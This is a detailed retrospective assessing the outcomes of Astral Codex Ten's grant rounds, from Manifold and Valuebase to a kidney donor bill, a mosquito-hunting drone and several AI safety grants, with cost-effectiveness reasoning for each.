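Manifold's founders, James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen, asked for money to build a prediction market with unusually loose rules. Anyone could post a question, however subjective, decide the answer with no appeal, and collect a small share of the money traded. Alexander gave them $20,000. In his announcement on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote, "I honestly have no idea how this would play out," and pointed out that users could build up a reputation for honesty and then rule falsely to steal everyone's money.

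They soon switched to play money, which removed most of the reason to cheat. After a year the site had about 10,000 markets and 300 users a day. By 2025 its users had created more than 150,000 markets and made more than 30 million trades. The founders had also started a conference, a dating site and Manifund. Chen eventually left the company to concentrate on Manifund, as he explained in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*

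Manifold has had more trouble making money. It tried a sweepstakes version in which users could win real prizes, but closed it. It told investors in a March 2025 letter that fewer people had used the sweepstakes than expected, and that looser American rules on election and sports markets now favoured established competitors such as Kalshi. The company, by then a team of three, planned to earn its income from job advertisements and business-sponsored forecasting tournaments.

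Stephen Grugett then returned to real-money betting with a separate company, MNX, which he and his colleague Ian Phillips founded in the autumn of 2025. MNX is an exchange for bets on the AI industry, including the value of AI companies. Digital Today reported that it had raised $6.4 million by June 2026. Alexander shared the launch announcement in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 423* and a job advertisement in *Open Thread 430*, where he called MNX "descended from ACX grantee Manifold".

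How much the grant contributed to this depends on what the founders would have done without it. They already had a play-money version online when Alexander announced the award, so the grant didn't start the project. His blog has also often linked to the site, and its readers were likely users of a prediction market. That free publicity may have been worth more than the $20,000 grant.

#### Valuebase

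Will Jarvis and Lars Doucet received $55,000 to show that a computer could value land cheaply and accurately. They wanted to promote a land value tax, which applies to land but not to the buildings on it. Alexander worried that counties might not adopt the tax even if the model worked perfectly.

The company they founded to build the model quickly raised a first round of $1.6 million from investors including Hydrazine, the fund of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (TechCrunch, 2023). A second round, led by the investment firm Narya Capital, raised $6.3 million, according to a Valuebase press release (2024). The two rounds total $7.9 million, which fits the $8 million that Jarvis and Parkinson give in *Enhancing Property Value Accuracy with Ensemble Modeling Techniques*, a set of slides for property assessors. Alexander gave a higher figure, $14 million, once as the company's worth and once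 as the amount it had raised. The two announced rounds support the lower figure for money raised.

The slides also trace the company's origin to a research grant, though they don't name ACX. They are better evidence of ACX's influence than a thank-you letter would be, because their audience was assessors, who had no grants to give.

Valuebase is still in business. According to the podcast listing from Valuebase (2026), Jarvis was still its chief executive in February 2026 and had recently hired a commercial property expert. The company says in the directory of IAAO, the assessors' professional association, that more than 30 American and Canadian jurisdictions use its software.

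The grant produced a very successful business. But an assessor can use the software to run an ordinary property tax more accurately, so having customers doesn't mean that anyone has moved to taxing land. Alexander's original doubt still stands. Doucet seems to have seen the same problem, because he left the company to campaign for the land tax itself.

#### Legal Impact for Chickens

The $72,000 grant to Legal Impact for Chickens was a more conventional choice. Its founder, a Harvard-trained lawyer, had worked for several animal welfare organisations, and Alexander's reviewers considered the project an unusually good opportunity. She argued that a successful suit against a company that kills 100 million chickens a year might slightly improve the lives of 80 million.

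Within a year, she had two employees and $800,000, and had filed a first lawsuit, which accused Costco executives of neglecting chickens. By the June 2025 update, the group had filed four suits. The clearest results concerned foie gras, which comes from ducks and geese. One suit stopped a butcher's shop in Washington, D.C., from selling it, and the group persuaded a Californian caterer by letter to drop it. A case against Case Farms, a large supplier to KFC, was before an appeals court in North Carolina.

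The group's most important legal development since then was a California court's 2025 ruling that it could sue the dairy company Alexandre Family Farm directly under the state's cruelty law. Alene, the founder, announced the ruling on the Effective Altruism Forum. A higher court refused the dairy's request to intervene. The ruling let the case proceed but didn't decide whether the dairy had mistreated its animals. If other courts agree, animal groups could sue farms that prosecutors leave alone, which might matter more than winning any single case.

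So the grant paid for a working organisation that sues farms, as intended. The better treatment of millions of chickens described in the application would require a victory or settlement against a very large producer, and none has been reported so far.

#### Growth Teams

Growth Teams received $75,000 to place long-term advisers with the governments of poor countries. The advisers would learn what each government wanted and help it attract industry. One country, Rwanda, was already interested. In 2022 Growth Teams reported raising $130,000 from other donors and holding a workshop with the Rwanda Development Board.

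By 2025 it said that its work on call centres had contributed to 2,000 formal jobs in Rwanda. It had expanded to Tanzania, Malawi and the Indian states of Goa and Meghalaya, and Open Philanthropy was among its supporters. In his list of achievements, Alexander credits his grantees with helping to create "thousands of jobs in Rwanda and other developing countries", a slightly larger claim than the group's.

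It is unclear how much Growth Teams "contributed to" the 2,000 jobs, since the call centres also needed investors, customers and a willing government. If Growth Teams caused all of them, and the $205,000 it had raised by 2022 was the whole cost, each job cost about $100. If the country would have gained nine-tenths of the jobs anyway, the cost was about $1,000 each. Even that would be a good result for a development charity, but only a comparison with similar industries or countries could show how many of the jobs Growth Teams caused, and neither Alexander nor the group offers one.

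### Three grants that led to little

Alexander gave $100,000 to RaDVaC, a group that published recipes for vaccines that anyone with a laboratory could make. About fifty people, mostly scientists and amateur biologists, had taken its coronavirus vaccine. Nobody had hard data on whether it worked, and Alexander didn't expect the group to get official approval for anything. He funded the group because it might improve access to vaccines in poorer countries, a far worse pandemic might make people unwilling to wait for regulators, and an independent group might find something large companies had missed. He also liked the idea of ordinary people doing what corporations do.

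In the first year RaDVaC published several nasal vaccines for the Omicron variants, worked on animal tests, and began trying to make RNA vaccines cheaper. The group stopped updating its website after 2022. Members still described new projects on Discord in 2025, including a "vaccine factory in a tube", but several had moved to AI safety. Alexander concluded that the group had made an interesting vaccine, failed to get past the practical and regulatory obstacles, and lost momentum as COVID became less urgent. He thought he should have foreseen this.

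His self-criticism is fair about the hope of wider access, because a vaccine without data or approval was never likely to reach many people. The case for insurance against a worse pandemic is harder to judge from the outcome, since no such pandemic has come. But such insurance needs a group that is still active when the pandemic arrives, and it was also foreseeable that $100,000 would not keep one together for long.

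Erik Mohlhenrich received $6,000 for Seeds of Science, a journal of unconventional research whose volunteer reviewers voted and commented on papers. An outside reviewer made most of the decision to fund it. The journal published about two dozen articles in 2023 and 2024, which Alexander said varied widely in quality, and closed in 2025. A related service that collects science blogs is still running.

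The project counts as delivered because Alexander had paid for work on a journal, and the journal appeared for several years. He hadn't expected much more. Its closure matters mainly to people who hoped it would change how science works, and $6,000 was a small price to find out whether it would.

Kraus's study of precision weighting, the weight the brain gives to its own predictions, never started. In 2022 he reported that finishing his PhD had taken too long but he still planned to begin. He later decided that the study would need more money than Alexander could realistically provide, moved on to something else and returned the grant.

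This failure cost the least of any in the round. Alexander could spend the full $40,000 again, so he lost mainly the chance to use it earlier. Kraus also helped by admitting the problem. RaDVaC had produced more with its grant after one year, but a funder who had known both results in advance would have preferred to fund Kraus.

### The Seattle vote

Troy Davis received $10,000 for a campaign to bring approval voting to Seattle. Under approval voting, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidates with the most marks win. His campaign collected enough support to put the proposal on the ballot in November 2022.

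The city council then added a rival proposal for instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates and the weakest are eliminated one by one. Three council members said they hoped neither proposal would pass, and Davis thought the second could be seen as a way of preventing any reform. Surprisingly, the council's proposal narrowly passed, and Seattle will use instant-runoff voting in 2027.

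The campaign failed to win approval voting, but the council responded by putting its own alternative on the ballot. The outcome fits best under "changed course", although the council and the voters, not Davis, made the change. Alexander wasn't sure whether to call the grant a success, but he listed the instant-runoff vote among the things that grantees had already accomplished.

A firmer verdict would also require knowing whether the new system is an improvement. In Seattle's primaries, all candidates appear on one ballot and the top two advance to the general election. Davis couldn't say whether ranking would work better than the old method there. He suggested looking at the general elections of November 2027. If they are unusually close, the primary has probably produced two strong candidates, and if they are one-sided, it probably hasn't. This test would be weak because a city holds only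 a few such contests at a time and they can be close for many other reasons.

### Money from later funders

Soon after Alexander made his awards, the FTX Future Fund began spending heavily on effective altruist causes. It gave Sklar's drug-trial project enough to employ two or three people full time. It also funded the Stanford group's biosecurity course for legislative staff. Open Philanthropy gave the oxfendazole developers $1.6 million, more than ten times Alexander's award.

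In his first follow-up, he wrote that this later money "may have been the most important result" of the programme, because it exceeded what he himself had given. According to the published figures, the oxfendazole project, Manifold, Legal Impact for Chickens, Klee's drug company and Growth Teams had together raised about $5.2 million from other sources by late 2022, more than three times the total for the whole round. That figure excludes the FTX grants to Sklar and Stanford.

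It is less clear whether Alexander caused any of the later funding, and he only hoped that his publicity and approval had helped. Large funders were looking for projects in the same fields at the same time and may have found these without him. They may also have chosen them for the same reasons he did, in which case his grant didn't make theirs more likely. If they did rely on his choice, they risked an information cascade.

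Some grantees credit Scott Alexander directly. Todhunter said that the grant had seeded his company, Dragonase, which has two small laboratories and a working prototype of a robot that grows cells. Koppel said that his grant had led directly to a startup that helps programmers understand unfamiliar code, although his original tutoring system came to little. These founders knew what their options had been in 2022, so their accounts deserve some weight, but they may have overstated the grants' role because they were writing to Alexander, who was asking whether his money had been well spent.

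FTX money stopped when the company went bankrupt in November 2022. Later cohorts couldn't count on another funder of that size arriving within months, so the first cohort's fundraising is a poor guide to what small grants usually attract. But Alexander can offer every cohort publicity. Several grantees told him that appearing on his blog had been as important as the money, and some had found employees or expert advisers that way. He was surprised, because he thought he had promoted them poorly.

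## The 2024 and 2025 ACX grantees so far

Alexander published his update in June 2025, sixteen months after he announced the 2024 awards. The table compares each promise in the Astral Codex Ten award list with the project's state in the update.

| Outcome | Projects | Money awarded | Which projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 13 | $565,000 | Lead-battery research in Nigeria; ozone study for ultraviolet lamps; Innovate Animal Ag; Spartacus (conditional pledges); Good Ancestors; African School of Economics; HealthLearn; biology videos; Apart Research; IVF clinic rankings; fish welfare in Türkiye; land value tax advocacy; tardigrade genes |
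| Changed course | 1 | $30,000 | Flu vaccines |
| Under way | 11 | $454,500 | Kidney donation bill; mosquito drones; salt reduction; land reform; smartphone pupil test; brain-wave replication; phage therapy; artificial kidney; forecasting for EU officials; genetic predictor of intelligence; planning software for agricultural aid |
| Stopped | 2 | $75,000 | Far Out Initiative; single-cell imaging |
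| Unknown | 6 | $184,500 | Pandemic team at the US drug regulator; Tarbell journalism programme; boundaries workshop; primer on political change; repeal of a law on runaways; the political career of "C" |
| **Total** | **33** | **$1,309,000** | |

Thirteen of the 33 projects (39%) had delivered. The share would be 58% if all six projects with unknown outcomes had delivered too. The first cohort had reached 48% by the same date, but its projects had had two more years to work.

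Advocacy grants are hard to label as delivered or under way. A grant for general advocacy counts here as delivered once the advocacy has taken place. The kidney grant was for a specific law, so it counts as under way until Congress passes that law.

A generous reader could add four projects to the thirteen. The planning software is a prototype. The project to teach forecasting to EU officials failed, but the adviser behind it now teaches them through a think tank. Tarbell and the boundaries workshop ran their programmes, but Alexander had no news of the parts he had paid for. A strict reader could remove four of the thirteen. The African School of Economics used its $100,000 to help start a research centre in Zanzibar, although the award description mentioned a campus. Joseph Caissie, whom Alexander paid to leave his job as Alaska's state assessor and promote the land value tax, has since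 stepped aside. Spartacus has run only small campaigns, and Apart Research sent no update. The count could be from 9 to 17.

Projects with small grants delivered more often than those with large ones in the first cohort, but less often in the second. Three of the second cohort's five $100,000 projects delivered, compared with two of the seven that received $10,000 or less. The type of project probably matters more than the size of the grant. The three large grants went to groups that teach, lobby or promote a technology, which can start work as soon as the money arrives, while most of the first cohort's largest awards went to biomedical projects.

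### Research that needs more than a year

Ten of the 33 grants paid for research in biology or medicine. Only two of those projects, each of which had promised a single step, had delivered by June 2025. Blueprint Biosecurity, a pandemic-prevention group, received $25,000 to study lamps whose ultraviolet light kills airborne germs but also produces ozone, which is harmful to breathe. It found that ordinary ozone filters could deal with the problem and posted a preprint. Joshua Morgan, a professor in California, received $8,000 to put genes from tardigrades, microscopic animals that survive extreme cold and radiation, into human cells. His team has inserted the genes but can't yet say whether the cells are tougher.

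Tugrul Irmak's artificial kidney is more typical. Irmak, who has severe kidney failure himself, received $80,000 to hire another researcher. An implant first needs a filter that lets fluid through quickly, keeps a protein called albumin in the blood and doesn't clog. Irmak coated some membranes with electrically charged polymers, and several did well in blood that wasn't moving. To imitate circulation better, he built a device that pumps 1.2 millilitres of human blood past a membrane for 20 minutes. The coated membranes let through only about a tenth as much fluid as uncoated ones, which rules them out for an implant in their present form. He is now trying to keep the coating out of the pores.

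That is reasonable progress for a year, but it's still unclear whether anyone will ever implant the filter. A Nigerian team with $60,000 for phage therapy, which uses viruses to kill bacteria, is at a similar point. It has isolated 34 viruses that attack a common cause of wound infections, and hopes eventually to put them in a gel for diabetic wounds. The two researchers who received $32,500 to repeat a study of brain waves and learning were still assembling their equipment and hadn't yet tested anyone. After a year, it's hard to tell which slow projects will eventually succeed. Oxfendazole, the worm drug from the first cohort, was still in mid-stage trials in June 2025, about three and a half years after its award.

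Duncan Purvis received $30,000 to persuade the World Health Organization to use a spare place in the seasonal flu vaccine for strains that might cause a pandemic. After going to WHO meetings, he decided this wasn't feasible, partly because the people he consulted feared it would make the public more suspicious of vaccines. He spent most of the money on computer models of how existing immunity would help in a flu pandemic.

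### Innovate Animal Ag and HealthLearn

Innovate Animal Ag received $100,000 to promote technologies for animal welfare, including machines that tell the sex of an embryo inside the egg. Alexander said when he made the award that egg farmers, who don't want male chicks, kill about 6 billion of them a year. Hatcheries can now use these machines to find male eggs and throw them away before they hatch.

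The first such machine in the United States started work at the end of 2024, after an egg producer announced in the *New York Times* that it was adopting the method. In the June 2025 update on Astral Codex Ten, the group said that its work had directly led the producer to do so. It also cited outside evaluators' estimate that the group had brought American adoption forward by more than seven years, which would spare over 2 billion chicks.

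The 2 billion is a forecast. Spread over seven years, it comes to nearly 300 million chicks a year, so the forecast depends on much of the industry following the first producer. If the group sped up the change by only one year, the total would fall below 300 million. The estimate also covers all of the group's work, including work that other donors paid for. Even so, few ACX grantees have any outside estimate of what would have happened without them. Alexander accepted the figure as plausible, adding that he counts chicks that never hatch as saved and that others may not.

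HealthLearn received $25,000 for online training of health workers in developing countries. Alexander funded it mainly because GiveWell considers such training one of the most effective uses of donations. HealthLearn says that more than 11,000 health workers in Nigeria have completed its newborn care course, and that the ACX money helped it get government approvals and finish an evaluation. The evaluation found that birth attendants gave better care after taking the course. HealthLearn put those results into its own model and concluded that the programme does 24 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people.

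There is evidence that workers took the course and that their practice improved, but the number of babies it saved comes from modelling. Alexander estimated between a few dozen and a few hundred. At $5,000 per life, the malaria charity would have saved five people with the same $25,000. If the training has saved 50, the ACX grant did as well if it deserves a tenth of the credit, which seems quite likely because the money arrived early and paid for approvals.

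This grant comes closer than any other from 2024 to meeting Alexander's benchmark, judging by results so far. It was also one of the least speculative, because the case for it was based on existing research.

### A drone that has killed a moth

Alex Toussaint received $20,000 to build a small drone that would find mosquitoes by sonar, as a bat does, and shred them in its propellers. Alexander at first thought the idea couldn't work on a large enough scale to affect disease. Toussaint claimed a $300 drone could in theory clear a city block in ten minutes, but none of the evaluators knew enough about drones to fully check his calculation.

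By mid-2025 Toussaint had a cheap sonar that could detect and follow a mosquito's wingbeats from more than three metres away. He also had software that steered a simulated drone into mosquitoes and away from walls. He expected to kill real mosquitoes by June 2025. An internal study, which he called "napkin-sized", suggested that the drones would be more cost-effective than insecticide-treated bed nets in and around cities.

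Toussaint's drone made its first midair kill, a moth, in July 2026, about a year late. *Mosquito-killing drone blasts bloodsuckers to bits* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes the video, in which Toussaint releases the moth in a small white room and the drone rams it after a chase of several seconds. His company, Tornyol, has backing from the startup investor Y Combinator and says it could make mosquito control 100 times cheaper.

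American customers can now reserve one of the company's drones with a refundable $100 deposit, according to TechRadar's *A mosquito-hunting killer drone is available for preorder*. The company plans to launch the drone in 2027, when customers will pay $1,100 outright or $50 a month. It says one drone can protect up to five acres.

Its other figures make that hard to believe for the first model. Microphones on the base station track insects up to about 8 metres away, so they cover roughly 200 square metres, or 1% of five acres. The drone flies for about five minutes and then recharges for 30, so it spends six-sevenths of its time on the ground. Later versions may carry the microphones themselves, which would help with the limited range.

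Alexander's doubts about scale remain reasonable, since a $1,100 drone for American gardens is far from controlling malaria in poor countries. Selling to gardeners first could still pay for the development, much as Trevor Klee hopes that cat medicines will pay for human trials. Alexander's $20,000 grant helped a team that now has a working prototype, other investors and a launch date. In the summer of 2026, the project was still under way, and the team hadn't publicly shown a drone killing a mosquito in flight.

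### The End Kidney Deaths Act

In 2024 Elaine Perlman received $50,000 to lobby for a law that would reward kidney donors. She works with the Coalition to Modify NOTA, named after the National Organ Transplant Act, which bans selling organs in the United States. The coalition's bill, the End Kidney Deaths Act, would run as a ten-year trial. Anyone who gave a kidney to a stranger would get a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years, even if they owed no tax.

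The campaign estimates that up to 100,000 people could receive a kidney in those ten years. In June 2025 it put the savings for taxpayers at up to $37 billion, or $370,000 per transplant. That is conceivable, because the government pays for years of dialysis for patients who don't get a kidney. In October 2025, however, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the campaign's estimate was $50 billion a year. Over ten years that would be $5 million per transplant, so the figure is probably a mistake.

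A first version of the bill appeared in August 2024. Supporters reintroduced it in the new Congress on 7 April 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), and the House referred it to two committees. As of 1 September 2026, the American Nephrology Nurses Association's *119th Congress Legislative Tracking Chart* (2026) listed no later action.

The nurses' association, which endorses the bill, lists 47 cosponsors, up from the 29 members of Congress Alexander reported in October 2025. Perlman claimed 60 in a March 2026 report in *Update on the End Kidney Deaths Act* (2026), a newsletter from Saving Lives of Kidney Failure Patients. The association's count may be out of date. In April 2026 Hawaii's House of Representatives voted 51 to 0 to urge Congress to pass the bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Urging the United States Congress to Pass H.R. 2687* (2026), though such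 resolutions don't bind Congress.

Any bill that this Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. One that was still in committee in September has very little chance of becoming law by then, though its supporters can introduce it a third time. In early December 2026 the Senate passed a different organ donor bill, the Living Donor Protection Act, which doesn't pay donors. The PKD Foundation (2026), a kidney disease charity, welcomed it for removing insurance and medical leave barriers.

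#### What the odds measured

In June 2025 Alexander wrote that prediction markets gave the kidney bill a 45% chance of passing, but warned that these markets had few traders. He didn't say by when it would have to pass. In October he said the odds of it passing in 2025 had fallen to 25%, but that he was optimistic about 2026 and 2027. He didn't name the markets either time.

One market that fits both figures fairly well is Manifold's *Will the End Kidney Deaths Act or similar legislation ...*, which stood at 43% in July 2025 and had fallen to 19% by mid-October. Under Manifold's rules, the question was whether the bill, or another giving kidney donors at least $25,000, would be signed into law before 31 December 2025.

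Most of this drop could have happened without any bad news. Suppose that traders in mid-July put the chance at 43% and thought the law, if it hadn't passed already, was equally likely to pass in any remaining week. By mid-October, only two and a half of the five and a half months were left, so the same opinion would imply a chance of about 23%, close to the actual 19%. The drop from 45% to 25% therefore doesn't show that the campaign was going badly.

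The starting figure was the stranger one, because in June 2025 the bill was in committee and the campaign was still looking for a Democratic senator to lead it alongside a Republican. Few bills in that position become law within six months. The 43% may have been too high, since traders have little reason to correct an optimistic price in a market with little money in it, though one failure can't prove it.

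Alexander gave Perlman another $94,000 in October 2025, for a total of $144,000. The malaria charity could save about 29 lives with that much money. If the law would save 10,000 people over ten years, a tenth of what the campaign hopes, the grants would only have to raise its chance of passing by 0.3 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. Full-time lobbying could plausibly do that, but no follow-up could detect such a small change, whether or not the bill passes. The case for the grants in 2027 will therefore still depend on the same guess about lobbying's effect as in 2024.

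### One team that split and one grant that came back

The Far Out Initiative was the most ambitious project in the cohort. It was inspired by a Scottish woman, then in her seventies, who has a rare mutation affecting pain and seems unable to suffer physically or mentally. Marcin Kowrygo received $50,000 for a team that wanted to reproduce her condition with drugs or gene therapy. The treatments might serve as painkillers, spare farm animals pain, or eventually abolish suffering.

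Ten months after the award, in December 2024, Kowrygo and several others left the organisation. Alexander attributed this to internal disagreements. Those who left said they had already had to abandon their original fast route to a therapy. They still thought the grant had been worth making, because it had revealed some dead ends, attracted talented people to the subject and led to developments they couldn't yet disclose.

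Nobody outside the team can check most of that. The project counts as stopped because the people Alexander had backed left without a therapy or a notable substitute, though they planned to keep working towards the same goal elsewhere. The outcome is also little evidence of whether the biology was sound, because the team broke up before it could find out. The investor Misha Gurevich had looked for this sort of risk in the first round, and a scientific reviewer would easily miss it.

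Andrew Luskin's grant ended sooner, because his team found that it couldn't accept the money and returned it. Alexander didn't explain why the team couldn't accept it. He had awarded Luskin $25,000 to develop a cheaper way of watching single cells in living animals through optical fibres, and the biology evaluators were excited about the project. It would be fair to leave this grant out of the count, since the money was available again for other projects, but doing so would raise the delivered share only from 39% to 41%.

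### The 2025 cohort

When Alexander published the list of 42 third-round winners in October 2025, two hadn't confirmed that they wanted the money, so the final number of grants may be slightly lower. He gave them until 1 November. One was Lewis Wall, who was awarded $50,000 to make peanut-based food for malnourished children in Tigray, Ethiopia.

Three earlier grantees returned and together received about 15% of the published total: Perlman, Good Ancestors and Kurtis Lockhart, whose research centre in Zanzibar got another $85,000. Other awards built on earlier ones less directly. After the reassuring ozone study, Aerolamp received $50,000 to manufacture germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. Gurevich, one of its founders, is a friend of Alexander's and a longtime evaluator for the programme, so an outside funder helped cover that grant.

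The largest award, $150,000, went to David Carel, who wants schools to use the air purifiers that many of them bought during the pandemic and then put away. Project Donor received $100,000 to help people hospitals have rejected as organ donors, for instance because they smoke or weigh too much. It says it has already led to more than 100 donations and may save a life for as little as $2,500, half the cost at the malaria charity. Unlike the kidney bill, this work doesn't depend on Congress, and hospital records could confirm the number of donations.

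Markus Englund received $50,000 for software that looks for invented data in scientific papers. He had scanned 92 papers and found irregularities in five, which led to two published corrections and probably a retraction. The grant pays for scanning another 20,000. If the same share has irregularities, someone will need to check nearly 1,100 papers before accusing anyone. Alexander asked readers who know statistics or biology to help.

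Several of the smaller grants should be easy to judge. Nino O'Shea-Nejad has $5,000 to review the evidence on whether electric shocks make shrimp unconscious before slaughter, and Ben Engebreth has $6,000 of computing time to search telescope data for new asteroids. Other grants will be hard to judge for a while, including $50,000 for a secret project to spare the mice raised as food for pet snakes.

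Alexander's earlier follow-ups came ten to sixteen months after the awards. If he keeps to that timing, the first results from this cohort should appear between August 2026 and February 2027. He expects the next round to open at about the same time. His last forecast was roughly right. In February 2024 he predicted a third round in January 2025 or January 2026, and it took place between those dates.

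## AI safety projects in the ACX rounds

Alexander takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and says he almost always approves when a grantee leaves another field for AI safety. But AI-related projects received about 6% of the published awards in 2021, 15% in 2024 and at least 10% in 2025. Nearly half of that money went to lobbying in Australia. In the first two rounds, none of the announced awards paid for a specific piece of alignment research.

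### Leaving alignment to richer funders

In 2021 Alexander thought AI alignment had plenty of money. In his February 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that Open Philanthropy, Founders Fund, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn would compete to support any really good alignment charity. If one came to him instead, he suspected that the big funders had already turned it down or that he was only a backup. His reviewers suspected the same of other applicants.

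He also reasoned that different funders' money is largely interchangeable, so if he had two equally valuable proposals, one on global poverty and one on AI safety, he should fund the first and ask the LTFF to fund the second.

The LTFF then offered to fund "every single good AI-related proposal" Alexander received, and another donor offered to pay for the ones the LTFF didn't want. Alexander sent the applications to Oliver Habryka and Asya Bergal of the LTFF, who took over the evaluation with their colleagues.

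As a result, his follow-ups leave out what may have been a large part of the first round. When Alexander announced his winners on Astral Codex Ten in December 2021, he wrote that the LTFF hadn't yet made its decisions, and his two later follow-ups don't list them. The LTFF publishes its own grants, but its reports don't show which ones began as ACX applications. The *December 2021* report (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) covers grants paid between August and December of that year, nearly all of them too early to be relevant. The *April 2023* report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the next sixteen months, when the fund paid about $12 million to 327 grantees. In addition, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants publicly.

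The six reported grants from January 2022, the first month after Alexander's announcement, all concern AI and total about $160,000. Charlie Steiner received $50,000 to research value learning, the problem of getting an AI to work out what people value, and Paul Colognese received $13,000 to study AI safety. It is unclear which of the six, if any, came through ACX.

Alexander didn't publish the number of transferred applications, which would have allowed at least a rough estimate of how many were funded. The LTFF accepted about 37% of all applications in those sixteen months, so 50 transfers, for example, would have produced about 19 grants, half as many as Alexander announced himself.

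By the 2024 round, the argument that alignment had plenty of money was weaker. The LTFF had raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less funding was available, and it estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 it was holding back about 40% of the grants that met the higher standard. A small funder could probably have made more difference in alignment than two years before.

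Alexander now had another reason to stay away, because he couldn't judge the proposals. In the 2024 award list on Astral Codex Ten, he apologised to several alignment applicants whose projects he hadn't been able to evaluate fully, and suggested they try an OpenAI grants programme before its deadline. He mentioned a personal rule against alignment projects but broke it twice in the same list, both times for organisations that would find and support researchers themselves. In one case, he said this saved him from having to work out which projects were promising.

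The table shows what became of the AI-related grants from the first two rounds by June 2025.

| Cohort | Project | Award | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Interviews for a professorship | $5,000 | Delivered |
| 2021 | Luca De Leo's start in AI safety | Not published | Delivered |
| 2021 | Australian lobbying | $90,000 | Delivered |
| 2024 | Good Ancestors | $65,000 | Delivered |
| 2024 | Apart Research | $59,000 | Delivered |
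| 2024 | Conceptual Boundaries Workshop | $40,000 | Unknown |
| 2024 | Tarbell journalism programme | $32,000 | Unknown |

Five of the seven AI safety projects delivered, compared with 32 of all 73 projects in the two cohorts. But most of the AI safety grants paid for work that is easier to complete than a drug trial, such as job interviews or lobbying.

### A professor and a student organiser

The smallest of these awards, at $5,000, may have been the best value. In 2021 a computer science doctoral student, whose name Alexander has kept private, was about to apply for professorships. Universities covered some of his costs, but he thought he could do better with extra money for travel and lost income. Alexander funded him partly because people experienced in building movements had said how useful it was to have members in senior academic posts.

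A year later, a top university had offered the student a job where he could research AI safety. In June 2025, Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that the student was leading AI safety research at a good university.

The student was already at a top university and ready to go to interviews, so he might have got the job without the grant. If the money raised his chance of a professorship by 5 percentage points, Alexander in effect paid $100,000 for one additional professor of AI safety. If it raised the chance by only 1 point, the price was $500,000. Even the higher price could be reasonable for decades of research and teaching. Nobody can tell from one successful job search which figure is closer, and outsiders can't look up the professor's work because he is anonymous.

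Luca De Leo was much more definite about the effect of his grant, saying in his 2022 update on Astral Codex Ten that he was 90% sure filling in the ACX form would turn out to be the most pivotal thing he ever did. By then he had an internship with an organisation that helps start AI charities and was trying to get an American visa. He was running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires by June 2025.

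An anonymous donor paid for De Leo's ACX grant. The LTFF also lists $14,000 for him in August 2022, to spend a year studying and getting into AI safety research. This may have been a second grant, but the stated purposes are almost identical, so the two entries may describe the same money. Either way, Alexander helped mainly by inviting applications and showing them to potential funders. He had claimed this as the advantage of small grant rounds, and De Leo's case is the clearest example among the AI grants.

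### Paying others to choose

The three organisations that Alexander first funded in 2024 left much less evidence. Apart Research, led by Esben Kran, helps people become alignment researchers. It didn't answer Alexander's request for an update, so he referred readers to the figures on its website and added that it seemed to need money urgently. The $59,000 grant counts as delivered because it was for the group's general work, which continued. Alexander doesn't mention any researcher or paper that it supported, so the outcome would be unknown if delivery required that kind of evidence.

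Even a full list of former participants wouldn't show how much Apart had achieved, because people who apply for AI safety training already want to enter the field and some might have done so anyway. If ten of a programme's 30 participants later find work in AI safety, but perhaps six would have found it without the training, the programme led to only four of those careers.

Chris Lakin and Evan Miyazono's Conceptual Boundaries Workshop brought together people interested in a theoretical approach to AI safety. The idea is that a safe AI might be defined as one that respects the boundaries that separate one agent from another, as a membrane separates a cell from its surroundings. The workshop already had funding when Alexander awarded the $40,000 grant, which was for promising research by the participants afterwards.

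Alexander reported in 2025 that the workshop had been a success and linked to an account of it. He didn't say who had received the research money or what they had done with it, so the grant's outcome is unknown. He had left the difficult choice of recipients to the organisers, and to judge the result he would also have needed to follow up with the people they chose.

Cillian Crosson received $32,000 for Tarbell Voices, part of a fellowship for early-career journalists. Alexander expected the money to go mainly to its work on AI. In 2025, he had no update from Crosson and could find no trace of Voices, but the wider fellowship had finished its first class of seven journalists and was working on the second.

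If the money went to the wider fellowship, it may still have been well spent. Grants for a named project within a larger organisation often have this problem. Caleb Parikh, a manager at the LTFF, described it in the fund's 2023 report when explaining a grant of about $73,000 for a workshop in Japan run by Conjecture, an AI safety company. An organisation has an incentive to request money for its most attractive project, even if it would have paid for that project anyway, because it can then spend its own money on something the funder likes less. Partly for this reason, Parikh treated the grant as only about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been.

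He didn't claim that this discount was reliable, and the right discount for Tarbell could be higher or lower. If the same discount applied, Alexander's $32,000 would have done as much good as $8,000 spent on something that would not otherwise have happened.

### People who moved into AI safety

Other grantees came to AI safety after Alexander had funded them for something else. Michael Sklar's drug-trial team switched because GPT-4 convinced its members that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. They renamed their company Confirm Labs and researched adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Sklar and a colleague later worked at the AI company Anthropic on a paper about transformer circuits, the internal mechanisms of language models. As of June 2025, he had recently returned to open research.

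Alexander approved of the change but wondered what the original project might have achieved. Sklar replied that AI would probably be able to write that kind of trial software by 2030 anyway. He was prouder of his team's new mathematical methods, since AI then had no clear path to such creative research.

The other case is "S", who received $10,000 in 2021 for a political career that Alexander wouldn't describe. S lost the election and now works at an AI policy think tank that Alexander says is well regarded.

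If a grant is meant to support a talented person, the project that person ends up doing matters less. The LTFF has sometimes made grants on this basis. When it gave Manifold's founders $200,000 in February 2022, Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated the application, wanted three good engineers to work on effective altruist projects and thought their team was worth keeping together. He wasn't relying on the success of play-money prediction markets. The grant could have met both aims even if the founders had dropped the prediction market a month later.

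Alexander didn't describe Sklar's grant that way. He wanted the US drug regulator to approve new trial designs more quickly, and the project hasn't brought that about. A donor who cared about medicine but not AI would reasonably consider the money lost. S's new job is closer to the original grant's aim, since think tank research can be part of a political career.

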